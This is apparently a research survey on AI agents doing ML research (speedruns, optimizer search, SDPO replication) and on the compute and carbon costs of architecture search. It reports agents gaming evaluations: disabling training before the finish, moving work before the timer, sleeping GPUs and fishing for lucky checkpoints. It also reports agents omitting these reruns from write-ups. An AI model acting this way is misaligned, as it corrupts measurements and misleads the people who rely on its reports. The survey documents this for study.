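Both results are measured by the same score that guided the search, taken after five minutes of training. A narrower model helps partly because more training steps fit into that time, and that advantage could disappear in a longer run.

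### Agents on the NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun provides a long history of human work for comparison. Participants try to train a model with 124 million weights to a loss of 3.28 as fast as possible on eight GPUs. METR (2026), an organization that measures what AI systems can do, classified the 77 records set between May 2024 and March 2026. Those records cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31x speedup, or about 4.6% per record on average. Changes that METR rated shallow or moderate, such as adopting a new library, account for a speedup of about 21x, and deeper ideas account for the remaining factor of 1.5.

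Four of the records credit an AI agent alongside a person, and METR rated none of the four as deep. In one, the agent noticed that the compiled code had silently failed to apply a setting for months. METR cautions against concluding that agents have shallower ideas than people, because there are only four such records and recent human records look much the same.

METR (2026) later ran agents on the speedrun, starting from record 78 and allowing up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, while the apparent gains of two older models were noise. The agents also tried shortcuts, such as switching off parts of training just before the finish, which improved the score but would be useless in practice. METR roughly estimates that people spend about $2,500 worth of labour on each 1% gain.

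### The optimizer speedrun

Another track of the contest fixes the network and the data and counts training steps instead of time. Contestants may change only the optimizer, the schedule, the starting weights and related settings. In May, the AI company Prime Intellect gave this track to two agents with internet access. The company's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports about 10,000 runs and a best result of 2,930 steps, when the human record was 2,990. The agents relied heavily on methods people were posting publicly at the time. When the rules required every idea to be new, neither agent improved on the baseline.

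In August the company repeated the test on a larger scale and cut off the internet. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* covers 153 agent runs with 18 models, each run on its own machine with eight H200 GPUs. The agents started from a tuned Muon recipe that needed 3,290 steps. People had by then reached 2,600, and the agents knew that a better method existed but not what it was. These are the best results for some of the models, with steps converted to speedups over the baseline:

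| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Final steps | Speedup | Share of the human gain | Days of agent time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 1.21x | 82% | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 1.13x | 54% | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 1.12x | 52% | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 1.09x | 39% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 1.08x | 36% | 6.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3,205 | 3,205 | 1.03x | 12% | 1.1 |
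| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.02x | 8% | 1.1 |
| Human record | | 2,600 | 1.27x | 100% | |

A speedup of 1.21x over a tuned baseline is large by the standards of earlier optimizer searches, but it combines many changes and doesn't account for any extra arithmetic per step. Fable may have come closer to the human record than the table shows. The baseline recipe qualifies at 3,250 steps under the contest's rules, and needed 3,290 only because Prime Intellect's test was stricter. If the stricter test also added 40 steps to the human record, Fable's gain would be 87% of the human gain.

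The ranking is less certain than the overall result. Prime Intellect started at least three runs for most models and continued the most promising one after about a day. At that point, two runs of the same model typically differed by 54 steps, more than the 35-step gap between Fable and Opus 5. Fable then ran for three times as long as Opus 5. Prime Intellect still found those two models ahead of the rest whether it compared them by time, number of experiments or words generated.

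### Similar ideas, different care

None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. Almost all the models found the same kinds of improvement: better rescaling of the gradients, limits on the size of weights and updates, learning rates that stay high for longer, and averaging the weights near the end of training. Prime Intellect attributes the gap between models mostly to how each model ran its experiments.

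Because training results are noisy, an agent claiming a record had to train its recipe eight times on fixed seeds and get an average loss below 3.27859, instead of just below 3.28. The chance of passing by luck alone was about one in a thousand. Prime Intellect introduced strict rules because models in earlier tests had exploited the statistical check, for instance by choosing how many samples to count. An automatic monitor found no cheating in hundreds of reports.

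Training eight times per idea would have been too slow for everyday testing, so the agents needed quicker ways to tell a small gain from luck. In about 60% of runs, the agent measured the noise itself instead of trusting the estimate in its instructions, which was slightly too high. These runs were concentrated near the top of the table. Many agents also found that a recipe's results vary much less between repeats with the same seed than between different seeds, so comparing two recipes on a shared seed reveals smaller differences for the same compute.

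Weaker models often rejected an idea after one bad run or mistook their own bugs for flaws in the idea. Grok 4.5 made a scaling error and twice abandoned a useful normalization because of it. Stronger models retested old failures whenever the recipe changed, and removed parts that no longer helped. Opus 5 set a new record by retuning a $\beta$ it had already tried under an older recipe. When single changes stopped helping, Fable tested pairs of changes that were harmful separately but useful together.

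Kimi K3 tested a more exact version of the Muon optimizer's update. Muon's usual formula leaves the singular values of an update scattered around 1, between about 0.68 and 1.13 by K3's calculation. K3 found constants that brought them within 0.1% of 1 in exact arithmetic, but using these constants in training did not improve the loss, which rose slightly from 3.2868 to 3.2890.

Prime Intellect does not assume that these recipes would work in large training runs, and says it is hard to tell whether the lack of new ideas comes from the contest or from a real limit of the models. The contest rewards small, reliable gains on a recipe that many people have already refined. An agent that spent a week on a radically different optimizer would probably go most of that week without an improvement.

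### Gaming the clock on CIFAR-10

A strict scoring procedure matters even more when the agent can affect how its work is timed. Fable 5 was tested on the CIFAR-10 speedrun, where the goal is to reach 94% accuracy in the least time on one A100 GPU. It started from a record of 1.98 seconds, and its best genuine result was 1.828 seconds. The automatic score had shown a 22% reduction in time, but human auditors found that the real reduction was only 7.6%.

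Fable moved part of the data preparation to before the clock started. It also resubmitted the same code to try to get a faster machine, and made the program sleep for 60 seconds before a timed run to let the GPU cool. In its notes, it used the word "genuine" only for changes to the algorithm and low-level code, which suggests that it could tell real improvements from these tactics.

Most of the genuine gain came from training first on images 24 pixels wide and later on the full 32. This is standard in ImageNet speed contests, but none of the public CIFAR-10 records had used it. Four of Fable's five runs found it. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 considered the idea but never tried it, and neither could improve on the record. When these two models started from an older recipe, most of their gains came from shortening a training schedule that the testers had deliberately padded.

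### An optimizer rewritten during training

The agents above changed the recipe between training runs. *Reactive Optimizers* (Bai, Liang et al., 2026) introduces OPAL, in which an agent changes the optimizer during a single run. The agent, Claude Opus 5.5, monitors the losses and gradients and can rewrite the update rule for each group of weights. For instance, it might lower one layer's learning rate after the loss rises suddenly. VeLO also adjusted its updates during training, but it did so using weights fixed in advance, whereas OPAL can write new code.

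Bai and colleagues designed OPAL for jobs that have no tuned recipe. They tested it by training the optimizer speedrun's network on Chinese, Thai and Kyrgyz text, or on the usual English text with a quarter of the batch size. In each case, OPAL matched or beat the best of five recipes from the speedrun. It also beat the official recipe for the image generator LightningDiT, lowering FID (a measure of the distance between generated and real images) from 2.18 to 1.83.

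A test on Amharic text separates the agent's contribution from ordinary tuning. The measure is bits per sentence, and lower is better:

| Starting recipe | Without OPAL | With OPAL |
|---|---|---|
| Official recipe | 83.48 | 81.11 |
| Official recipe with a tuned learning rate | 80.89 | 80.73 |

Tuning the learning rate alone gained 2.59 bits, more than OPAL's 2.37 from the same starting point. OPAL added only 0.16 bits to the tuned recipe, a gain so small that it would need repeated runs to confirm. OPAL still compares favourably when only one training run is possible, because tuning the learning rate takes several. But OPAL carries nothing over from one run to the next, and unlike the Lion search, it doesn't produce a reusable formula unless a person extracts one from its edits.

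### Matching a method the agent has not seen

Inventing a method is different from improving an existing recipe step by step. In *InnovationEval*, the research group Epoch AI tested whether agents could match a recent human invention that was missing from their training data. The invention was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a post-training method in which a language model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Post-training is the stage after a model has learned to predict text.

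*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarizes results from GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, which each had 3,000 GPU-hours, a strong baseline and no internet access. Fable's method did not improve performance. Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it slowed training. At similar running times, the part of the method that followed the rules achieved 15% of SDPO's gain, and Sol seems to have copied that part from techniques it already knew.

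Both agents overstated their results. When progress stalled, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best outcomes. If results vary at random around the same average, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 standard deviations above it, even if the training recipe has not improved. Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its final write-up, and Sol left its reruns out of its write-up.

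Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training but still did not fully match it. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with a partial reimplementation that did not credit the original. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. The older Fable 5 fell short even when given the paper's text. So part of the difficulty was making a known idea work, which is consistent with the differences in experimental care on the optimizer speedrun.

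The test covers only one invention, which Epoch AI chose after it had succeeded. Many human projects with the same budget would also fail to match SDPO, so the 15% result does not measure how agents compare with a typical research team.

### Two rejected papers

The agents in all these tests had a metric to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) instead gave agents the central research questions of two unpublished conference submissions, one on the personas of language models and the other on detecting when tabular data has changed. An agent running on Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model calls and additional GPU credits. The original researchers then graded the agent's papers as conference reviewers would.

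They rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had completed all the engineering without help, and their initial ideas resembled those of the human researchers. But they tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped the most ambitious ones within ten hours and presented weak negative results as findings. Automated reviews identified many of the problems in time to fix them, but the agents mostly added caveats and finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

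GPT-5.6 Sol made nearly all the same mistakes when it repeated one of the projects with different agent software. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* also acknowledges that members of the team are known for a particular position in the debate over self-improving AI. They have published the reviews so that others can check their judgment.

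Neither project aimed to find a better training recipe, so the rejections are little evidence of how far agents can improve an optimizer. They are more relevant to the search for ideas whose value does not show up quickly in a score. A research agent can in principle write any program, so its search space is far wider than those of the older searches, but it may still abandon a good idea after one poor experiment.

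## What the searches cost in compute, money and carbon

The usual unit of compute for a search is the GPU-day, one GPU running for one day. It doesn't account for the GPU's speed, and chips have changed a great deal since 2016. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) reports that over eight years, memory per chip grew from 16 to 192 gigabytes and memory bandwidth grew about tenfold.

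### Search costs from 2016 to 2026

The table therefore adds a rough conversion to days on a TPU v2, the chip used in the Evolved Transformer, Primer and Lion searches. One TPU v2 counts as 3.6 P100 GPUs, a ratio Google researchers derived for small Transformers, and one P100 counts as 1.6 of the older K40s, a ratio implied by a footnote in the NASNet paper. The conversion for H100s and H200s uses peak speed, about 990 trillion operations per second against 46 trillion for the TPU v2. Any of these conversions could be off by a factor of two.

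| Search | Cost in accelerator-days | Rough TPU v2-days | Not included |
|---|---|---|---|
| First controller search, 2016 | 22,400 (K40) | 3,900 | tuning and final training of the winner |
| NASNet, 2017 | 2,000 (P100) | 550 | ImageNet training |
| AmoebaNet, 2018 | 3,150 (K40) | 550 | 14 comparison runs, tuning, ImageNet training |
| ENAS, 2018 | 0.5 (GTX 1080 Ti) | 0.1 | final training |
| DARTS, 2018 | 4 (GPU) | 1 | 1 day to select a cell, 1.5 to train it |
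| MnasNet, 2018 | 3,800 (GPU, outside estimate) | unclear | final training |
| Evolved Transformer, 2019 | 1,360 (TPU v2) | 1,360 | trial searches, full-size training |
| AutoML-Zero, 2020 | 50,000 per run (processor cores) | not comparable | the other 19 runs |
| Primer, 2021 | 1,150 (TPU v2) | 1,150 | retraining the best 100, larger tests |
| VeLO, 2022 | 120,000 (TPU) | 120,000 or more | later tests |
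| Lion, 2023 | 3,000 (TPU v2) | 3,000 | control runs, larger tests |
| DiscoRL, both rules, 2025 | 7,800 (TPU cores) | unclear | tests on new games |
| ASI-Arch, 2025 | 830 (GPU) | 18,000 if H100s | language-model tokens |
| Best optimizer-speedrun agent, 2026 | 70 (H200) | 1,500 | tokens, the other 152 runs |

The 2026 agent used about a twentieth of the Evolved Transformer's compute by the raw figures, but about the same amount after conversion. All 153 agent runs probably took around 1,500 H200-days in total. This estimate is based on the run times that Prime Intellect lists for each model's best run and on the assumption that the other runs lasted about a day each.

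Even the basic figures are uncertain. Zoph and colleagues give the 2016 search as 800 GPUs for 28 days, but White and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Architecture Search: Insights from 1000 Papers*, give two weeks, which would halve the total. Pham and colleagues put NASNet at 450 GPUs for three to four days, not 500 for four. The MnasNet figure comes from *Efficient Deep Neural Networks* (2019), which timed the training of one such model and multiplied by 8,000. That work promotes a rival method, FBNet, which needed only 9 GPU-days. Some sources also get the units wrong. The NASNet footnote labels 22,400 GPU-days as "GPU-hours", and *A Survey on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) lists AmoebaNet at 3,150 GPU-hours instead of GPU-days, which is 24 times too low.

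The compute left out of a published figure can exceed the figure itself. Real and colleagues' comparison of search methods took 15 full-scale runs, or about 47,000 GPU-days, not counting the runs that tuned the methods. For Lion, Chen and colleagues report that each search used 100 chips for about 72 hours, and two rounds of five searches give the 3,000 chip-days. The random-search and tuning controls each used four times the compute of one search, which would add another 2,400 chip-days. Some of the final tests ran for days on 512 TPU v4 chips, which are faster, and two days of that is more compute than the whole search.

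For agents, a figure in GPU-days mainly leaves out the cost of language model calls, which can be a substantial part of the total. These calls cost less than $1,500 for each of the two rejected papers. By comparison, the best speedrun agent's 70 H200-days would cost about $3,400 at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour.

### The carbon dispute

Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019), in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, estimated that the Evolved Transformer search had emitted 626,155 pounds (284 tonnes) of carbon dioxide. That is about five times the lifetime emissions of a car, fuel included. They knew that the search had run for 979 million training steps. They also knew that the large Transformer took 84 hours to train for 300,000 steps on eight P100 GPUs, and they assumed the search had trained models of that size:

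$$979{,}000{,}000\times\frac{84}{300{,}000}\times 8\times 0.2855 \approx 626{,}000\ \text{pounds}$$

The last factor is the emissions from running one GPU for one hour. It is 189 watts of power, multiplied by 1.58 to account for cooling and other data-center needs, and by the US grid average of 0.954 pounds of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour.

Two years later, Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, put the true figure at 3.2 tonnes, 88 times lower. Most of them worked at Google, and they included all three designers of the Evolved Transformer. Their correction breaks down as follows:

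| Factor | Assumed in 2019 | Actual search | Reduction | Tonnes left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | | | | 284 |
| Size of model | large Transformer | base Transformer | 2.3x | 122 |
| Tokens per step | 32,768, on 8 chips | 4,096, on 1 chip | 8x | 15.2 |
| Hardware | P100 | TPU v2 | 3.3x | 4.6 |
| Data-center overhead | 1.58 | 1.10 | 1.4x | 3.2 |
| Grid (kg per kWh) | about 0.43 | 0.431 | none | 3.2 |

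The first two corrections multiply to 18.7x, and both come from the proxy task. The search trained small models on small batches, but these details were scattered across the paper describing it. The remaining 4.7x comes from better hardware and a more efficient data center. Clean electricity contributed nothing, because the search ran in Georgia, where the grid was about as carbon-intensive as the US average. Patterson and colleagues calculate that the same search in Google's Iowa data center would have emitted 0.6 tonnes after counting the company's clean-energy purchases.

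Outsiders can check the 18.7x from published papers, though not Google's power measurements. In their 2019 paper, Strubell and colleagues also listed the search at 32,623 hours on a TPU v2, which was almost exactly right, but they left its emissions blank because Google had not published the chip's power use. Their GPU estimate amounted to 2.2 million chip-hours, 67 times as many. That gap is far too large for two chips of the same period, and was already a clue that the GPU estimate was wrong.

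One error lowered the 2019 estimate instead of raising it. The estimate assumed that a P100 system draws 189 watts, but Google measured an average of 271.

Many readers then made a much bigger mistake by taking the emissions from the whole search as those from training one model. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*, trace this error through several later papers. They report that training a medium-sized Evolved Transformer takes 120 TPU v2 hours and emits 2.4 kilograms, about 120,000 times less than the widely repeated figure. Their calculation deducts clean power that Google bought on the same grid in the same hours. Without that deduction, training emits 14.3 kilograms, about 20,000 times less than the repeated figure. None of these figures include emissions from manufacturing the chips or constructing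 the buildings.

The dollar estimates had a similar problem. In 2019, Strubell and colleagues priced the search at $44,000 to $147,000 on TPUs, and up to $3.2 million on GPUs. Patterson and colleagues priced 120 TPU v2 hours at $40. At that rate, the whole search would cost about $11,000. The TPU prices probably differ because Google's cloud rents these chips in boards of four, and Strubell and colleagues seem to have used the price of a whole board for each chip.

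Much of the 2019 argument still holds. Strubell and colleagues also examined the logs of a language-processing model that one of them had developed by hand. Training it once took 120 GPU-hours. Developing it took 4,789 jobs over 172 days and used 9,998 GPU-days in total, about 2,000 times as much. Cloud computing for the project would have cost $103,000 to $350,000, which most university groups could not afford. The correction doesn't affect these numbers, and Patterson and colleagues endorse the main recommendation, that researchers publish the compute they use.

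The ordinary human project in the case study used several times as many GPU-days as NASNet or AmoebaNet, though on different GPUs. Comparing the resources used by automated search and human design would require many more logs like this project's, and hardly anyone publishes them.

### Cheaper searches and what they gave up

Sharing weights between candidates cut the compute needed for a search by a factor of about 1,000 and barely lowered the best accuracy in image classification. The figures below are for phone-sized networks on ImageNet and come from *Neural Architecture Search on ImageNet in Four GPU Hours* (2021) and *UNAS* (2019). P-DARTS and PC-DARTS are later versions of DARTS.

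| Source of the network | GPU-days | ImageNet error |
|---|---|---|
| NASNet-A | 2,000 | 26.0% |
| AmoebaNet-C | 3,150 | 24.3% |
| DARTS, as published | 4 | 26.7% |
| DARTS, best of four new runs | 4 | 25.2% |
| P-DARTS | 0.3 | 24.4% |
| PC-DARTS | 3.8 | 24.2% |
| Random cell | about 250 | 25.6% |
| ShuffleNetV2 (human design) | none | 25.1% |

The methods that used less compute were also less reliable. DARTS's published result differed by 1.5 points from the best of four new runs, partly because of luck and perhaps partly because of different training. That difference is larger than its 0.4-point lead over a random cell. Earlier tests showed that shared weights can rank candidates almost at random, so a good final network is weak evidence that the search chose well. Weight sharing also has limits at larger sizes. The Evolved Transformer rejected it because a network containing all the candidates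 would not fit in memory, and because it was hard to start such a search from the Transformer.

Smaller proxies carry a similar risk. In *BNAS* (2020), shrinking the network used during an ENAS search from eight cells to five shortened the search from 0.38 to 0.26 GPU-days but produced much worse designs. Primer's search was more cautious. Although So and colleagues wanted the best model after 24 hours of training, they stopped at 7 hours, by which point a plain Transformer had come within 90% of its final perplexity. That reduced the compute needed by 3.4x, and dropping weak candidates early reduced it by another 6.25x. Without either shortcut, the search would have taken about 25,000 TPU-days. But both biased the search against designs that start slowly and finish well.

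Tabular benchmarks shift the compute from running searches to building the table. Filling in NAS-Bench-101 took over 36,500 TPU-days, about 12 times as much as the Lion search. Searches simulated with the finished table take almost no compute, so researchers can repeat them hundreds of times. That makes them the most reliable comparisons of search methods available, but they can't discover anything new, because the table already contains the result for every architecture they can try.

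### When a search pays for itself

A search pays when it costs less than the training it later saves:

$$C_{\text{search}} < s\, C_{\text{later}} \qquad\text{with}\qquad s = 1-\frac{1}{M}$$

Here $C_{\text{later}}$ is the compute that later training would have used without the discovery, $s$ is the fraction saved, and $M$ is the compute multiplier. A 2x speedup saves 50% of that compute, a 1.1x speedup 9%, and a 1.01x speedup 1%.

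Patterson and colleagues argue that the Evolved Transformer easily met this condition. Google used it for Meena, a chatbot whose training emitted 96 tonnes. They estimate that an ordinary Transformer would have emitted 48 tonnes more, which is 15 times what the search emitted. This saving of a third seems to come from translation experiments rather than measurements on Meena, and the independent tests described earlier found no general advantage for the design. But a saving of just over 3% on Meena alone would have offset the search's emissions.

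Their 2022 paper adds that a search is a net gain if people train the resulting model "more than a few times". That is true only for large models. On the original translation task, the Evolved Transformer saved about 10 kilowatt-hours per training run, so it would take about 750 runs to save the 7,500 kilowatt-hours that the search used.

For Lion, the search cost of 3,000 TPU v2-days comes to about $6.4\times10^{21}$ operations, at the speed Patterson and colleagues measured in the Evolved Transformer search. The later training needed to repay it depends on which result one believes:

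| Saving | Later training needed (TPU v2-days) | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (2x, as reported for a model trained on books) | 6,000 | $1.3\times10^{22}$ |
| 9% (1.1x) | 33,000 | $7\times10^{22}$ |
| 1% (1.01x) | 300,000 | $6.4\times10^{23}$ |
| None (typical of tuned language-model tests) | never | never |

If the 2x gain were general, Lion would have recovered the compute used in its search after an amount of training equal to about 4% of GPT-3's, which took $3.14\times10^{23}$ operations. In tuned comparisons on language models, Lion saved no compute, though it may still have recovered its search compute through image generation or Google's advertising models. VeLO needs much more training to recover the compute used to develop it. Even a 4x speedup would have to apply to 160,000 TPU-days of training, and Rezk and colleagues point out that the case for using so much compute depended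 on VeLO working on new kinds of task.

AlphaEvolve's tiling rule achieved a 1% saving for Gemini. AI companies rarely publish the compute behind their largest models, so this estimate assumes a round $10^{27}$ operations for a frontier training run in 2026, about 3,200 times the compute for GPT-3. One percent of that is $10^{25}$ operations, enough for more than 1,500 searches the size of Lion's. If a GPU costs $2 an hour and sustains 400 trillion operations per second, the training run costs about $1.4 billion and the saving is worth $14 million. A Lion-sized search would cost about $9,000 at the same rate. Even if only one search in a thousand produced a real 1% gain, all thousand would cost about $9 million, less than the gain would save in a single training run.

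Confirming the gain takes much more compute than finding it. Small proxies are unreliable, so a company would want to test a new optimizer at a reasonable scale before risking a frontier run on it. Two test runs at 1% of frontier scale, one with the new method and one without, would use $2\times10^{25}$ operations, twice what a 1% gain would save on one frontier run. A company that tests ten candidates this way to find one that gives a 1% gain would need about 20 frontier runs to recover the compute. With a 10% gain, it would need two. Tiling rules largely avoid this use of compute because they can be timed without a training run.

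## What a hit rate can say about the ideas left

Whether further searches would justify their compute depends on how many useful ideas remain. Past finds can help estimate that number, but only when combined with some information about the searcher.

### The chance of finding an idea

An idea is in the reachable set if the search can express, propose and recognize it. The chance of finding it is therefore the product

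$$P(\text{found})=P(\text{in the space})\times P(\text{proposed, if in the space})\times P(\text{recognized, if proposed})$$

The first factor is 1 if the search space can express an idea and 0 if it can't, so its average over the whole stock of ideas is the share that the space can express. In the Lion search, it was 0 for Muon. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their space also lacked the functions needed for advanced second-order optimizers, which use the curvature of the loss, so a longer search would not have found those or Muon.

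The last factor can be small even when a gain is real. Suppose an idea improves the score by one standard deviation of the noise, and the search keeps only candidates that score at least two standard deviations above the old best. The search will keep this idea 16% of the time.

If the three chances are 50%, 10% and 50%, their product is 2.5%, and a single find suggests a stock of about 40 ideas. If the searcher's chance of proposing an idea is 1% instead of 10%, the same find suggests about 400. The expected number of finds is the size of the stock times the chance of finding each idea, so a small stock searched well can yield as many finds as a large one searched badly.

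### Two million random optimizers

Three properties of a search space are easy to confuse. Density is the share of candidates that are good enough. Existence means there is at least one. Reachability means a given searcher can find one within its budget.

The Lion search shows how far apart they can be. Before running evolution, Chen and colleagues scored two million random programs, and none beat AdamW. If a share $q$ of programs were better than AdamW, the chance of missing them all in $n$ draws would be $(1-q)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest density that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

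$$q\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}=\frac{3}{2{,}000{,}000}=1.5\text{ per million}$$

This tightly bounds the fraction of programs that are better than AdamW, but hardly limits how many there could be. There are about $10^{32}$ programs as long as the AdamW program that started the search. At no more than 1.5 per million, anywhere from none to about $10^{26}$ of them could be better than AdamW.

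Evolution then found better programs. One run trained about 25,000 programs. The same number of random draws would have had less than a 4% chance of including one better than AdamW, even at the highest density the bound allows. Evolution did so much better because it started from AdamW and tried small changes, and good programs can be common near a good program even when they are almost absent elsewhere.

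The comparison is inexact, because the two experiments probably used different proxy tasks. Each program in the main search took up to 20 minutes to evaluate. At that rate, two million evaluations could take about 28,000 chip-days, nine times the compute of the whole search, so the random programs must have had a much quicker test. The bound applies to that quicker test, and a program could beat AdamW on one task and lose to it on the other.

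Real and colleagues attribute evolution's advantage over random search in AutoML-Zero to stepping stones, which are partial discoveries that already improve the score. Suppose a program needs four particular instructions, and a random guess gets each one right one time in 100. Guessing all four together takes about $100^4$, or 100 million, tries. If each correct instruction improves the score by itself, a search that keeps its progress needs only about 400 tries. If the instructions help only in combination, the search still needs about 100 million, even though the density of correct programs is the same in both cases.

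### No new method in 153 runs

The same formula applies to the research agents on the optimizer speedrun, where Prime Intellect counted no fundamentally new method in 153 runs. If the runs were independent, the chance of a new method per run is below about 2% at 95% confidence. This bound applies only to those models, on that task, with that much time. At a rate of 2%, about 100 of 5,000 runs would still find a new method, though some would find the same one.

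The runs were probably not independent, since they shared a starting recipe and mostly found the same improvements. If all the runs of one model count as one trial, there were only 18 trials, and the bound rises to 15%. For a single model with three runs, the bound is 63%, which is almost uninformative.

Laplace's rule of succession gives an estimate of the hit rate rather than a bound on it. The rule adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the data, so 153 trials with no successes give an estimate of 1/155, or 0.6%, and 18 trials with none give 5%. Both estimates depend heavily on the rule's assumption that, before the experiment, every rate from 0 to 100% was equally likely.

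### Estimating what has not turned up

When a search has produced many finds, the repeats among them contain more information than the total. Suppose a group of agents makes 60 successful changes to a recipe, which come down to 20 distinct ideas. Six of the ideas appear once, four appear twice and the rest appear more often. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next successful change will use a new idea is the number of ideas seen once, $f_1$, divided by the number of draws:

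$$\frac{f_1}{n}=\frac{6}{60}=10\%$$

This is because a change picked at random from the 60 has a 6 in 60 chance of using an idea that none of the other 59 uses. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) traces the method to Alan Turing and I. J. Good's work at Bletchley Park in the 1940s. The method requires independent draws but no assumption about how common each idea is.

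The estimate is rough when the sample is small. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts its worst-case average squared error at about $0.61/n$ for $n$ draws. With 60 draws, the typical error is 10 percentage points, as large as the estimate. Reducing it to one point would take about 6,000 draws. Small chances are especially hard to estimate in relative terms, and *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that no method can do it reliably for every distribution.

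The estimate also gives a probability, not a number of ideas. A 10% chance of something new could come from one unseen idea or from a thousand very rare ones. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) describes methods for estimating the number, such as the Chao estimator, which is usually written $f_1^2/(2f_2)$, where $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the numbers of ideas seen once and twice. In the example, this gives $36/8=4.5$ unseen ideas. Statisticians usually treat the result as a minimum, because extremely rare ideas barely affect the counts.

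Kornish and Ulrich (2011), in *Opportunity Spaces in Innovation*, applied similar reasoning to real ideas. Groups of students proposed new products and ventures, and raters judged which proposals were essentially identical. If there are $T$ equally likely ideas, then $n$ proposals should contain about

$$u=T\,(1-e^{-n/T})$$

distinct ones. One group made 290 proposals for products that college students might buy for under $50, and 271 were distinct. Solving for $T$ gives about 2,100 ideas, with a 95% interval from 1,300 to 3,300. Allowing some ideas to be likelier than others raised the estimate only to about 2,300.

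The definition of a distinct idea mattered more. There were 271 distinct ideas when two proposals were treated as identical if at least 70% of raters thought they were. With a threshold of 50%, there were 252, and the same formula gives a total of only about 1,000. Counting optimizers raises the same problem, since Lion could be considered a new idea or a variant of Signum.

Kornish and Ulrich describe $T$ as the number of ideas that an unlimited supply of similar people would eventually produce, so schoolchildren and surgeons asked to invent surgical instruments would give different totals. Meincke, Mollick and Terwiesch (2024), in *Prompting Diverse Ideas*, found that a language model's total also depends on how it is prompted. They asked GPT-4 for products for the same market and estimated that it could produce about 3,700 distinct ideas with a basic prompt, and 4,700 with a prompt that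 told it to list ideas first and then make them bolder and more different. The number of possible products was the same in both cases. Meincke and colleagues state that their method estimates only how many ideas a particular technique can find, not how many are in the space.

For the same reason, a searcher that begins to repeat itself has not necessarily exhausted the field. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), a language model proposed research ideas in batches, and the number of distinct ideas eventually levelled off. This is good evidence that the model was running out of ideas, but weak evidence that few ideas were left on those topics, because ideas that a searcher would never propose don't affect how often it repeats itself.

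### Two searchers with the same training

Comparing two searchers seems to offer a way around this problem. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If the catches contain $n_1$ and $n_2$ fish, with $m$ in both, the population is about

$$N\approx\frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

Suppose one laboratory's agents find 20 useful ideas, another's find 30, and 12 of the ideas are the same. The second laboratory found 12 of the first one's 20 ideas, or 60%. If it also found 60% of the useful ideas the first one missed, its 30 ideas are 60% of the total, so the total is 50. The two laboratories have found 38 between them, which leaves 12 still to be found.

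This calculation assumes that the two searches are independent. *On the estimation of population size from a post-stratified two sample capture-recapture* (2017) notes that the assumption often fails in public health and demography. People who appear on one list are more likely to appear on the other, which makes the estimate too low.

Language models trained on the same papers should have the same problem. Suppose there are 200 useful ideas. Fifty are close to published work, and two models each have a 50% chance of finding any given one. The other 150 are unlike anything in the training data, and each model has a 2% chance of finding any given one.

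| | Ideas close to published work | Other ideas | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| Expected finds per model | 25 | 3 | 28 |
| Expected overlap | 12.5 | 0.06 | 12.6 |

The formula gives $28\times28/12.6\approx62$ ideas, less than a third of the true 200. If each model were equally likely to find any of the 200, their sets of 28 would share only about four ideas instead of 12.6. The estimate is close to 50, the number of ideas near published work, because the other 150 hardly affect the overlap.

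*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) provides some direct evidence of such overlap. It examines the answers of 15 language models to open-ended prompts on 12 topics. Among answers that could be grouped by their main idea, the most common idea accounted for 48% on average. Two rewordings of the prompt lowered this to 34% and 35%, so the overlap depends partly on how people prompt the models.

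Even a rough limit on how much the searchers depend on each other can give a useful range. *Dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (2020) shows how to turn such limits into intervals for the size of a population. As a simplified example, suppose shared training makes the overlap one to four times as large as it would be for independent searchers. The two laboratories' results then imply a total of 50 to 200 ideas, with 12 to 162 still to be found.

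### How the best of many draws grows

The size of the gains from the ideas left matters more than the number of ideas. In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, Jones (2022) treats each new idea as a random draw from a distribution of values and asks how the best value grows with the number of draws, $K$. After $K$ independent draws, the chance that the next one sets a record is about $1/K$, whatever the distribution.

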